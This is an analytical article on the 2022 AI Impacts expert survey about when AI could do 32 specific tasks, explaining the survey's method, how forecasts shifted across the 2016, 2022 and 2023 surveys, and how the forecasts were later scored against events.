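# The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI: Forecasts for Specific Tasks

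## What the survey asked and how its answers were combined

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sent several thousand machine learning researchers a questionnaire about the future of artificial intelligence. Some questions were about human-level AI and its risks. For another 32, the researchers estimated when an AI system would be able to do a specific task, such as translating text, folding laundry or writing a school essay. Many of the dates they gave were only a few years away, so anyone can soon check the answers, which makes them an unusually useful test of expert judgment.

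AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated a 2016 survey whose results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Katja Grace led both surveys. AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions so that it could treat changes in the answers as changes in opinion, as its *FAQ* on the method explains. A different team surveyed the field in 2019, but it reworded so many questions that AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also noted that researchers expected AI to do many of the tasks within a decade, so their forecasts could later be checked against events, giving "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts".

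### Who answered

The 2022 respondents had published papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, in 2021. AI Impacts randomly divided the list of these researchers between itself and another survey team, contacted about 4,271 people from its share, and accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August 2022. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

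The respondents know machine learning but not necessarily robotics, and three of the 32 tasks need a robot body. Grace and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that authors at the two conferences represent machine learning rather than all of AI, and they suggested surveying roboticists too. Academics may also be overrepresented. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that people working in industry were only 61% as common among those who answered the 2023 survey as among those who did not. Having too few of them is a weakness for questions about what a rich laboratory could build.

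AI Impacts showed each person only a few of the tasks, picked at random, except that people who had taken an earlier survey got their old questions again. Grace and colleagues give no count per task for 2022, but their totals allow a rough estimate. In all, 711 people gave 5,218 answers to questions about dates, and cleaning removed 219 of these. Subtracting about 460 answers on human-level AI and about 1,200 on the automation of jobs leaves some 3,300 for 32 tasks, or roughly 100 each. The same method gives about 258 per task for 2023, close to the "around 250" that the paper reports, so the 2022 estimate is probably not far off. In 2016, the number per task ranged from 24 to 52.

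### The 32 tasks

The table groups the tasks and shows which phrases in AI Impacts' questionnaire specify how well the machine must perform.

| Group | Tasks | Where the wording sets the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Language and speech (6) | Translate ordinary text; translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document; translate speech after learning from subtitled films; transcribe speech; read text aloud; answer a bank's phones | Phone banking "without annoying customers more than humans" |
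| Games (8) | StarCraft 2; Go; poker; new Angry Birds levels; all Atari games; half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play; a random computer game after under 10 minutes; explaining a machine's moves | StarCraft "given a video of the screen", winning at least half the games against the best humans |
| Code (2) | Learn to sort long lists; write Python for simple algorithms | Code that is "concise, efficient, human-readable" |
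| Questions and essays (4) | Factoid questions; open-ended factual questions; questions without a definite answer; a high-school history essay | An essay that would earn high grades "and pass plagiarism detectors" |
| Music and fiction (3) | A Top 40 song; a song in a given artist's style; a bestselling novel or story | A complete song "as an audio file" |
| Mathematics and physics (3) | Publishable theorems; the Putnam student competition; the laws of a virtual world | Theorems proved routinely, "including generating the theorems to prove" |
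| Robots (3) | Fold laundry; run a 5 km city race; assemble any LEGO set | LEGO with "non-specialized robotics hardware" |
| Learning from few examples (3) | Recognise an object after one picture; group unfamiliar kinds of object; show a filmed scene from a new angle | Recognition "in a wide variety of settings" |

The short task labels leave out important conditions. "Go" requires a machine to beat the best players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". Machines had beaten the best players years earlier, but without this limit. According to a note under the question, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had played perhaps a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life. A successful system would have to learn from about 2,000 times fewer games than AlphaGo. "Fold laundry" requires a robot to match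 the median clothing-store employee in both speed and neatness.

The human standard for comparison also varies by task. It is a novice in the random computer game, a typical person in the transcription task, and the fastest runners alive in the 5 km race. A race has a winner, but two careful judges could disagree about whether a song is "good enough to reach the US Top 40", since the song need not actually chart.

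AI Impacts kept the descriptions almost unchanged between 2016 and 2022. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, mention only "minor edits" for accuracy. Two of these are easy to find by reading the two versions side by side:

- In the task on all Atari games, the 2016 text says that games such as Frostbite "have posed problems" for deep Q-networks, an early kind of game-playing system. In 2022 they "initially posed problems".
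- In the number-sorting task, the 2016 text says that Neural Turing Machines, a kind of network with an external memory, "have not been able to do this". In 2022 the note is confined to "the original" machines, which "could not".

Both edits changed the background notes but not the standard for achieving the tasks. Other notes were not updated. The 2022 questionnaire still told respondents that deep networks "currently" often needed hundreds of examples to learn a category, and cited a 2015 paper in support.

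AI Impacts also kept every task, whether or not its own researchers thought machines had already done it. The form had no box for "already feasible", so respondents who believed a task was already feasible could only enter zero years or a probability of 100%.

### What "feasible" means

Respondents forecast when each task would be feasible, not when a machine would first perform it in public or when a product would go on sale. A task counts as feasible if at least one of the richest and best-equipped laboratories "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to, regardless of whether any lab would.

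This means a task can become feasible well before anyone demonstrates it. If a leading lab shows a laundry-folding robot in June 2025 after nine months of work, the task was feasible by September 2024 at the latest, because a lab that started then finished within a year. If the work took three years, the task became feasible during the final twelve months or earlier, and a forecast of "mid-2024" could be right even though nobody had seen a robot do the job by then.

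The definition is harder to apply when no system has been shown to do a task. A lab has little to gain from beating professionals at Angry Birds, so the lack of such a system in a given year is weak evidence that nobody could have built one. A demonstration can show that a task is feasible, but without one, someone has to judge whether the best labs could do it if they tried, which is a kind of forecast.

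### Two ways of asking

AI Impacts wrote every question about dates in two forms and randomly assigned half the respondents to each form. Each person got the same form throughout.

Under the fixed-probabilities wording, the respondent gives the number of years until a task has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. Under the fixed-years wording, the respondent gives the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues give the periods for the 2016 survey as 10, 25 and 50 years. Both wordings collect three points on a curve showing how the respondent's probability rises with time, and someone with settled beliefs would produce the same curve either way.

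In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the fixed-years wording produced systematically later forecasts than the fixed-probabilities wording. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, gives the clearest published example, which concerns the job of retail salesperson. With the fixed-years wording, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. With the fixed-probabilities wording, about 85% of respondents thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or sooner. For human-level AI, the 2023 forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years with the fixed-probabilities wording and after 34 years with the fixed-years wording.

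Respondents were randomly assigned to one of the two forms, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain gaps this large and regular. The wording itself affects the answers, which I consider more than a small technical flaw. The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI lists this effect among the signs that the forecasts may be inaccurate. The researchers do not know which form is closer to the truth, so they give the two equal weight.

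The fixed-years form is also weak on the near future because its shortest period is ten years. Half of the 2022 respondents therefore never gave a probability for any date before 2032, and any estimate of their views on 2023 or 2026 comes from the curve that the analysts fitted to their answers.

### From three numbers to a curve

The analysts need that curve in any case, because "50% after 8 years" and "30% within 10 years" are different kinds of answer and cannot be averaged directly. They use the gamma distribution, a standard description of waiting times, which has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ measured in years. F(t) is the probability that the task is feasible within t years.

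Take an invented respondent who gives 3, 8 and 20 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% points. The computer looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

(F(3) − 0.10)² + (F(8) − 0.50)² + (F(20) − 0.90)²

With k = 2 and θ = 5, for example, F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/5)·e^(−t/5). This gives 12%, 48% and 91% at the three points, and the squared errors add up to about 0.0012. The computer adjusts k and θ until this sum stops falling. The same procedure is used for answers to the fixed-years form, except that the years are 10, 20 and 50 and the respondent gives the probabilities.

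The analysts can use the fitted curve to find a probability for any date. The candidate above gives 19% after four years, though the respondent gave no estimate for that date. The curve also starts at zero on the day of the survey, so it can't represent a belief that a task is already feasible, and the method can never return a date in the past.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. Adamczewski checked how much this matters and found that most of the fits were acceptable. In the worst ones, the curve matched two answers but missed the third, always the 10% or the 90% one, by a wide margin. One respondent had given a 90% chance at 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

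### Averaging the curves

The last step is to average the curves, one date at a time. With n respondents, the combined probability for t years ahead is

(F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the aggregate forecast is the date at which this average reaches 50%. Averaging the respondents' *years* instead would be hopeless, because a few people answer "never" or name an enormous number. In the 2023 data on the automation of all jobs, the median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. In an average of probabilities, a person who says "never" adds roughly zero at each date and does no further damage.

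The aggregate forecast can differ from the median forecast, which is the middle respondent's answer when asked when a task has a 50% chance. Only people with the fixed-probabilities wording answered that question directly, so the median forecast leaves out the half of the sample that tends to give later dates. The 2017 paper labels a column of years for each task "median", but those years are midpoints of the averaged curve, so they are aggregate forecasts.

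Averaging also lets extreme answers shift the result when opinion is lopsided. If five respondents' curves gave probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 80% for five years from now, the median would be 10%, but the average would be 23% because of the one high value. If the same five curves gave 10%, 90%, 95%, 98% and 100% for thirty years from now, the median would be 95%, but the average would be only 79% because of the one low value.

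Adamczewski compared the two methods on six questions, which covered human-level AI, the automation of all jobs, and four particular occupations. In all six, the average gave higher probabilities than the median in the early years and lower ones later. Of the technical choices he examined, only the choice between average and median had a large effect on the numbers. He chose the median mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years, but he had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

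For the 32 tasks, the early years matter most, and the choice of method could change how bold the researchers appear in those years. It also limits comparisons between surveys, because an aggregate forecast from 2016 and a median forecast from 2022 could differ by several years even if no researcher had changed their mind.

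## How the forecasts moved between 2016, 2022 and 2023

According to Grace and colleagues, 56% of the researchers who answered in 2022 said that their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 18% said that it had progressed faster in the first half. Yet for most of the 32 tasks, they forecast later dates than respondents had in 2016.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander compared the median forecasts from the two surveys. Of the 32 dates, 27 moved later and five moved earlier. The table shows half of the tasks, including all five whose dates moved earlier. A plus sign means a later date.

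| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Shift in years | Years remaining, 2016 → 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | −29 | 50 → 15 |
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | −24 | 35 → 5 |
| Bestselling novel or story | 2046 | 2032 | −14 | 30 → 10 |
| Unknown language from one bilingual text | 2036 | 2032 | −4 | 20 → 10 |
| Simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | −1 | 10 → 3 |
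| Read text aloud | 2026 | 2027 | +1 | 10 → 5 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | +1 | 10 → 5 |
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | +2 | 7 → 3 |
| Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | +3 | 10 → 7 |
| Recognise an object after one picture | 2024 | 2027 | +3 | 8 → 5 |
| Translate ordinary text | 2023 | 2027 | +4 | 7 → 5 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | +4 | 4 → 2 |
| Fold laundry | 2021.5 | 2027 | +5.5 | 5.5 → 5 |
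| Questions without a definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | +6 | 10 → 10 |
| Go, with a human's amount of practice | 2024.5 | 2032 | +7.5 | 8.5 → 10 |
| Poker | 2019 | 2027 | +8 | 3 → 5 |

Across all 32 tasks, forecasts moved later by a mean of about one year and a median of three years. The three largest moves in the table were all towards earlier dates, which pulls the mean down. Only half of each task's respondents count towards a median forecast, so a typical 2016 date comes from one or two dozen answers.

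Grace and colleagues report a different count in their 2025 journal paper, with three of 18 tasks moving earlier than in 2016 and 15 moving later. They don't list the 18, and they describe them as the tasks "asked in 2016", although the 2016 survey covered all 32. They probably used the 18 tasks in the main chart of the 2017 paper, which were chosen because a short label could describe them accurately. In Alexander's medians, three of those 18 also moved earlier (theorems, the Putnam and the novel) and 15 moved later. The other two tasks that moved earlier, the unknown language and Python code, were not in the chart, so the two counts agree if these are the right 18.

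### Later dates and shorter waits

The 2016 and 2022 surveys were six years apart, so a forecast date could move later even as the expected wait got shorter. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to be able to fold laundry in five and a half years. In 2022 the median was five years, which moved the date from 2021 to 2027.

The change in years remaining is the shift in the forecast date minus the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. By this measure, 25 of the 32 tasks moved closer, five stayed the same distance away, and two, Go and poker, moved further away. The poker answer is odd, since a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. The median time remaining across the 32 tasks fell from ten years to five.

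The number of years remaining shows how near researchers thought a task was, while comparing the forecast dates shows whether their expectations had changed. If progress had gone as the 2016 respondents expected, the dates should have stayed about the same. A later date suggests that the 2022 respondents saw less progress on that task than the 2016 respondents had expected.

Eight of the 2016 medians, including those for poker, StarCraft and laundry, fell before 2022. The survey form did not allow answers in the past, so the dates for these tasks had to move later. They make up almost a third of the 27 dates that did. Only the size of their shift is informative, because respondents could have answered "zero" or "one year" but mostly gave between two and five.

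### Do people name a distance that sounds reasonable?

Alexander suggests that many respondents have no worked-out view of when AI will be able to do a task and instead give a number of years that sounds reasonable. He compares this with "Platt's Law", named after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to be about 30 years ahead. On this account, respondents say "six years" to mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless. They would give the same answer in 2022 as in 2016, so the predicted dates would move six years later. If respondents kept to their original dates and learned nothing new, the dates would not move. Alexander takes the median shift of three years to mean that the truth is about halfway between these two cases.

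The figure of three years hides a good deal, however. Only two tasks moved by exactly three years. Eight moved by one year and five by exactly six, and the size of the shift depended heavily on how far away the task had seemed in 2016:

- Thirteen tasks had a 2016 median of less than ten years. Their median shift was five years, close to what Platt's Law predicts.
- Fifteen tasks had a median of exactly ten years. Their median shift was one year, close to no change of date at all.
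- Four tasks had a median of 20 years or more. All four moved earlier, by between four and 29 years.

The law describes the short forecasts fairly well and the others badly. It also fails for forecasts of human-level AI, the kind that inspired it. Grace and colleagues report that the aggregate forecast moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey. If it had stayed the same number of years away, it would have moved to 2067.

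Regression to the mean could produce some of the same pattern. Each 2016 median came from only a dozen or two answers, so some tasks will have looked unusually near or far because of who happened to be asked. When AI Impacts asked a new and larger group, the nearest dates would tend to move later and the farthest earlier, even if no one had changed their mind. This seems unlikely to explain all of a drop from 50 years to 15, but it could explain some of it.

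### Ten years in 2016, five years in 2022

The best evidence for Alexander's suggestion is that so many of the medians are round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 tasks had a median of exactly ten years. In 2022, 16 had a median of exactly five years and another six had exactly ten.

The median forecast for eight tasks fell from ten years in 2016 to five years in 2022, which moved their expected dates from 2026 to 2027. These tasks include transcribing speech, reading text aloud, assembling LEGO and working out the laws of a virtual world, which have little in common technically. The one-year delay may only reflect rounding. A respondent who still expected 2026 would have had to answer "four years" in 2022, and none of the 32 tasks had a median of four. People who round to multiples of five would answer "five" instead, delaying the date by a year even if their expectations hadn't changed.

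Of the 27 dates that moved later, 16 are weak evidence of growing pessimism, including the eight that could only move later. The other 11 are stronger evidence. They include the dates for translation, phone banking and the 5 km race, which moved four to six years later.

The five tasks that stayed the same number of years away in both surveys all had round-number forecasts. Learning to sort long lists and beating novices at half of the Atari games were five years away, while the 5 km race, the random computer game and the questions without a definite answer were ten years away. This is what one would expect if respondents chose the number of years by feel.

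Even well-informed respondents may have given round answers, because the fixed-probabilities question called for a number of years, which encourages answers in fives and tens. The medians also conceal that the researchers, as a group, regarded some of the 15 "ten-year" tasks of 2016 as harder than others. The aggregate forecasts for these tasks, which Grace and colleagues published in 2017, ranged from 7.8 years for transcribing speech to 14.8 for working out the laws of a virtual world. A habit of rounding also does not explain why the usual round number fell from ten to five, since respondents who were repeating a familiar number would have said "ten" again.

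A shift of one or two years in a median forecast is too small to interpret, because the answers come in steps of about five years.

### Different people, or different opinions?

According to Alexander, only about 45 of the 2022 respondents (6%) had also answered in 2016, so the forecasts could have changed because different people were asked.

AI Impacts used the same definition of an expert in 2016 and 2022, and the response rates were similar, at 21% and 17%. But the field had grown between the surveys. The 2016 team contacted 1,634 authors from the two conferences, while half of the 2022 list came to about 4,271, so the population was roughly five times as large. Its makeup could affect the forecasts, because in 2016 respondents who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI 44 years sooner than those who had studied in North America. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference.

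A general change in temperament cannot fully explain these shifts, though. If the newcomers had been more cautious, all the dates should have moved later, including those for theorems and the Putnam, and if they had been more hopeful, the forecasts for near tasks should not have moved so much later. They were possibly more cautious about near tasks and more hopeful about distant ones, but that only restates the pattern without explaining it.

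The cleanest way to test whether forecasts have changed is to ask the same people twice. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) did this for *Forecasting AI Progress*, in a survey begun in September 2019. They contacted a new group of NeurIPS and ICML authors and wrote again to everyone who had answered in 2016. Of the earlier respondents, 41 gave usable task forecasts.

Among the new respondents, 13 of 18 tasks had earlier dates than in 2016. The dates moved about 29 years earlier for the Putnam, 25 for the bestseller and 12 for theorems. The recontacted respondents, however, showed no significant change across the tasks as a whole, and those with the fixed-probabilities wording even gave longer timelines than they had three years before (p = 0.04). This might suggest that the earlier dates came from a change in who responded rather than from people changing their minds. But the recontacted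 group had only 41 people, with fewer than ten matched pairs for any single task, and even in the larger sample the tests for an overall difference gave conflicting results.

The 2019 survey also changed the wording, asking when a task would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. The new standard is easier to check but harder to meet. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that a later date in 2019 may only reflect the expected delay between feasibility and publication, while an earlier date must mean that opinion has changed. The recontacted group's longer timelines are therefore weak evidence that its members had become more pessimistic.

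The earlier dates are also less certain than that argument implies, because the team changed other details too. The LEGO task now allowed specialised robot hardware, which the 2016 version had ruled out, so the earlier LEGO date could reflect an easier task. The history essay became a ten-page college essay, which is harder. Under the fixed-years wording, respondents gave probabilities for 1, 5 and 10 years ahead instead of the 10, 20 and 50 that Zhang and colleagues report for 2016. People asked only about the next decade may well give answers that imply earlier dates.

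The count of 13 also depends on the method. The team took the median of the parameters of the respondents' curves instead of averaging the curves, which puts the 2016 forecast for a bestseller at 2059. The simple median of the same survey is 2046. Based on simple medians from the fixed-probabilities wording in both years, at least nine of the 18 tasks had later dates in 2019 than in 2016, including translation, phone banking and laundry. I would not rely on this survey to judge whether near-term forecasts moved earlier or later.

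The 2019 survey is more informative about the distant tasks, where all the methods agree. Its median forecasts were 20 years for theorems, 12.5 for the Putnam and 15 for the bestseller, or roughly 2039, 2032 and 2034. Most of the large drop between 2016 and 2022 had therefore happened by 2019, before the release of GPT-3, the language model that first drew wide attention to the approach behind ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early progress with transformers, the type of network these models use, may explain the change for the bestseller. Each median comes from only about 20 people, so the dates are imprecise.

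### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about four months after the 2022 survey closed. AI Impacts asked the same 32 questions again in October 2023. Grace and colleagues count 21 aggregate forecasts that moved earlier this time and 11 that moved later; on average, the forecasts moved one year earlier. More than a year had also passed between the surveys, so the average number of years remaining fell by about two, whereas under Platt's Law it would have stayed the same.

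The forecast for writing a bestselling novel moved earlier by more than the forecast for any other task. Forecasts for playing StarCraft, assembling LEGO and folding laundry were among those that moved later. This pattern fits the view that respondents were reacting to progress in language models and saw less reason to change their minds about games and robots. ChatGPT's release between the 2022 and 2023 surveys also fits that view, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from that of everything else that happened in those months.

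The average change of one year for tasks is small compared with the change for human-level AI, which was forecast to arrive 13 years sooner over the same period. Part of the reason is that short forecasts cannot fall by much, since a task expected in five years can come at most five years closer.

The evidence that forecasts moved is thin for most single tasks and more convincing for the tasks overall. Grace and colleagues compared 2022 and 2023 answers from respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording and found a statistically significant difference at the 5% level for seven of the 32 tasks, all towards a shorter wait. One or two would be expected by chance. However, the test appears to compare years remaining, which would shrink by about a year even if nobody's expected date had changed. The confidence interval excludes a fall of one year for only three of the seven: transcribing speech,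 answering questions without a definite answer, and writing a novel.

The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, but this probably had little effect on the forecasts. For 30 of the 32 tasks, forecasts from researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML were within about seven months of forecasts from those who had not. The exceptions were phone banking, where the two groups differed by 1.3 years, and the task covering all Atari games, where they differed by 4.5 years.

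By 2023, only two of the 32 tasks had an aggregate forecast more than ten years away. Grace and colleagues reported 12 years for discovering the laws of a virtual world and 22 years for proving publishable theorems. Although forecasts had become more optimistic since 2022, many tasks still had later dates than in 2016.

In October 2025, AI Impacts described the results of a 2024 survey as "coming soon". It has since published them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The subtitle refers to advanced AI in general, and the forecasts for the 32 tasks may not have moved the same way. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for human-level AI moved one year earlier, while most task forecasts moved later.

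## How the forecasts scored when first checked in 2023

By early 2023, some of the forecasts could be compared with events. Patrick Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 answers in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. A few months later, Alexander graded the answers from both 2016 and 2022. The 2016 respondents did well in both exercises and the 2022 respondents did badly in Alexander's, but both results are less clear than they look.

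### Levermore's score for the 2016 forecasts

Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated that the 2016 respondents had expected about nine.

The survey took place six and a half years before his check, but he scored the forecasts at five and a half years because a lab may need most of a year to build a system for a task that is already feasible. He counted only public results and acknowledges that this probably makes his count too low, since labs may have kept some systems private and may have had no reason to build others.

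For each task, he took the median number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. He then used the highest of these probabilities that the respondents had expected by the cut-off, or 10% if they had expected none of them by then. The Brier score is the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if AI had done the task and 0 if not. Three tasks show how this works:

| Task | Years to 10%, 50%, 90% | Forecast used | Done? | Squared gap |
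|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 0.9 | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Simple Python code | 3, 10, 20 | 0.1 | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 0.5 | No | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |

The 32 squared gaps add up to 6.80, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

The score covers only the fixed-probabilities wording, because none of the dates in the fixed-years wording had arrived. It therefore leaves out some much more cautious answers. The median chance that AI could produce a Top 40 song within ten years was 27.5% under the fixed-years wording and 50% under the fixed-probabilities wording.

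### Right about the pace, less so about the tasks

Levermore tested whether other forecasts would have scored better. Making every date 1.5 times as far away would have given a score of about 0.26, and making every date 1.5 times closer would have given 0.29. He concluded that the respondents were about right on the overall speed of progress. He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, which gave 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the respondents knew which areas would advance fastest.

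The evidence for that second conclusion is weak. Suppose a forecaster had expected nine tasks out of 32 but had no idea which ones, and so gave each task a chance of 9/32, or 28%. The score would be

(10 × (1 − 0.28)² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 ≈ 0.216

The respondents' score of 0.2125 is barely better. Levermore's shuffled score of 0.31 also came from a single random shuffle, and it is worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. Roughly one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts.

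The respondents had some success telling likely tasks from unlikely ones. AI had done four of the eight tasks with a forecast of 0.5 or 0.9, but only six of the 24 with a forecast of 0.1. With so few tasks, though, this difference could easily be luck.

Levermore thought his rounding rule unfairly penalised the respondents because it ignores any probability between the three points. Rounding down does worsen their score on tasks that AI had done. For Python code, a straight line between the 10% and 50% points gives 24% at the cut-off instead of 10%. But rounding down improves their score on tasks that AI had not done. For Angry Birds, the straight-line method gives 80% instead of 50%, which is a much larger error. Across all 32 tasks, the two effects nearly cancel, and the score with straight lines is 0.216, the same as for giving every task 28%. Stretching or shrinking the dates still worsens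 the score, to about 0.23 and 0.25, but by less than Levermore found.

Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. AI had failed at four of the seven tasks with a forecast of 0.5: StarCraft, Angry Birds, the quick-learning Atari task and laundry. It had succeeded at six tasks with a forecast of only 0.1, including writing Python code, transcribing speech and two kinds of question answering. In 2016, researchers had recently seen machines master Atari games and Go, and they may have expected other games to follow quickly.

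### Alexander's two verdicts

Alexander used three judges to decide which tasks AI had done, and he dated each success. For the 2016 forecasts, his list of 11 successes is Levermore's ten plus the school essay. The two men had discussed their rulings, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they had worked separately. In his acknowledgements on LessWrong, Levermore thanks Alexander for comments on a draft.

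Alexander reports that the 2016 respondents forecast six tasks too early and six too late, and showed no clear lean towards optimism or pessimism. The dates in his table give a slightly different count. AI did six tasks sooner than the median forecast and two in the forecast year, while eight were late or overdue.

He judged the 2022 forecasts much more harshly. By the time he wrote, AI had done nine of the tasks, all of them earlier than the median forecast.

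Poker is the clearest case of a task that AI had already done when respondents forecast a later date. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat professional players at Texas hold 'em, including a World Series of Poker champion, and all three judges agreed that this met the standard. The 2022 respondents forecast 2027. By Alexander's dates, AI could also group unfamiliar objects and write simple Python code in 2021, but the median forecast for both was 2025.

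He considers whether these were unfair trick questions. A few respondents did answer "zero years", but others may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something already done and that they had misunderstood the task. To test this, he looks at five tasks that the judges credited to ChatGPT. Nobody had publicly done these tasks when the respondents answered, so the questions should not have seemed strange. The median forecasts were still far off:

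| Task | Median years remaining in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Factoid questions | 4.5 |
| Learning to sort long lists | 5 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 5 |
| Explaining a machine's moves | 9 |
| Questions without a definite answer | 10 |

Alexander gives the correct answer as three months, the time until ChatGPT's release. Under the survey's definition of "feasible", the answer was zero, because if ChatGPT could do these five tasks in November 2022, they were already feasible that summer. The respondents could not have known what OpenAI was about to release, but the question asked them to estimate what the best labs could do, and they underestimated it.

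The 2023 respondents still put such tasks in the future. The fitted curves could only give future dates, but the length of the predicted waits is still informative. According to Grace and colleagues, the average wait for poker under the fixed-probabilities wording was only about a year shorter than in 2022, so the expected date had hardly moved, although the estimate is imprecise. The respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel before it could explain its moves in a game, even though Alexander's judges had credited a system released almost a year before the 2023 survey with explaining its moves.

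### How well the harsh verdict holds up

In mid-2023, nine tasks counted as early and none as late, but no 2022 forecast could yet have proved too optimistic, because the earliest median was 2024, for Angry Birds. Every task was either early or still undecided, so even excellent forecasts would have produced a one-sided result. Several of the 2016 medians had already passed, so those forecasts could have proved wrong in either direction. The contrast between the two groups may therefore be smaller than it looks.

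Alexander has a better argument based on the respondents' 10% dates, the dates by which they gave each task a 10% chance of being achieved. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about one task in ten, or roughly three of the 32, should ever be achieved before its 10% date. Within a year of the survey, eight of the nine successes had already come that early. The eight were not independent, since five came from a single product and three had happened before the survey. Even so, the respondents were clearly too confident that these tasks lay years away.

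The range from the 10% date to the 90% date is an 80% confidence interval, because the respondents left a 10% chance on each side. Alexander calls it a 90% interval, which makes a miss seem somewhat more surprising than it is but does not change the comparison between eight tasks and three.

His two tables also disagree. In the one for 2016, AI had learned to show a filmed scene from a new angle in 2021 and to transcribe speech in 2022. In the one for 2022, it had done neither. The choice affects both verdicts:

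- If AI had done both tasks, the 2022 respondents were too late on 11 tasks instead of nine.
- If it had done neither, the 2016 respondents were too late on only four tasks and too early on eight, which is less balanced than he suggests.

Finally, Alexander compared the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to do the tasks with the order in which it did them. He found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Angry Birds, the task they expected soonest, was still not done. But a high correlation was hardly possible, because half of the tasks had the same median of five years and AI had done only nine of them. The 2016 forecasts do not look much better on this measure, with a correlation of about 0.29 between Levermore's rounded probabilities and his outcomes.

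### Disputes over what counted as done

Both exercises depend on yes-or-no rulings that reasonable people disputed. Commenters on Levermore's post challenged several of his rulings. The table shows five of these and what his overall score would be with each one reversed on its own.

| Task | Levermore's final ruling | Forecast used | Score if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to sort long lists | Done | 0.5 | 0.21 |
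| Simple Python code | Done | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| High-school history essay | Not done | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| StarCraft | Not done | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Explaining a machine's moves | Done | 0.1 | 0.19 |

Two of the disputes don't affect the score, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the task was done. Deciding any one of the other three differently would change the score by 0.025, which is several times the respondents' lead over a forecaster who gives every task the same probability. If Levermore had counted the essay as done, the respondents would have scored slightly worse than that forecaster.

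The list-sorting task requires a system to learn to sort lists much longer than those in its training data, without being given the form of the solution. Levermore counted it as done because of a sorting method that uses machine learning, which its developers had tested on up to a billion numbers. The method was over three times as fast as a standard sorting routine, but that doesn't clearly show that it had worked out how to sort. Alexander's judges also counted the task as done, but because of ChatGPT. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the survey's authors, objected to counting language models for either of the coding tasks, but he accepted Levermore's ruling on this one because the system was not a language model.

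The question about Python code describes a system "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. OpenAI had trained Codex, its code-writing model, on public code that included many versions of the sorting algorithm, so critics thought it had been given far more than that. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives with the task, and that otherwise the wording would have been "trained only on". His reading is plausible, but under it the condition would add little difficulty, and the 2016 respondents may have had the stricter version in mind.

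Levermore ruled that AI had not yet met the standard for the school essay. He had found no public example of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that earned high marks, and one history teacher had given two of its essays 9 out of 20 or less. In the LessWrong comments, a reader reported asking ChatGPT the survey's own example question, on whaling and the industrial revolution. A history teacher gave the result 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. Levermore later wrote that GPT-4, the more capable model OpenAI released in March 2023, probably met the standard, but he left his ruling unchanged because his cut-off was in February. Alexander counted the essay as done in 2023, the year the 2016 respondents had predicted.

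**StarCraft.** DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the very best. Levermore first counted this as a success and then changed his mind. One reader defended the original ruling, arguing that DeepMind had deliberately limited how fast the program could act and that a lab could probably beat anyone by removing the limit. The survey did ask what a lab could build, but nobody had tested this claim. The task also requires playing from a video of the screen, which AlphaStar did not do.

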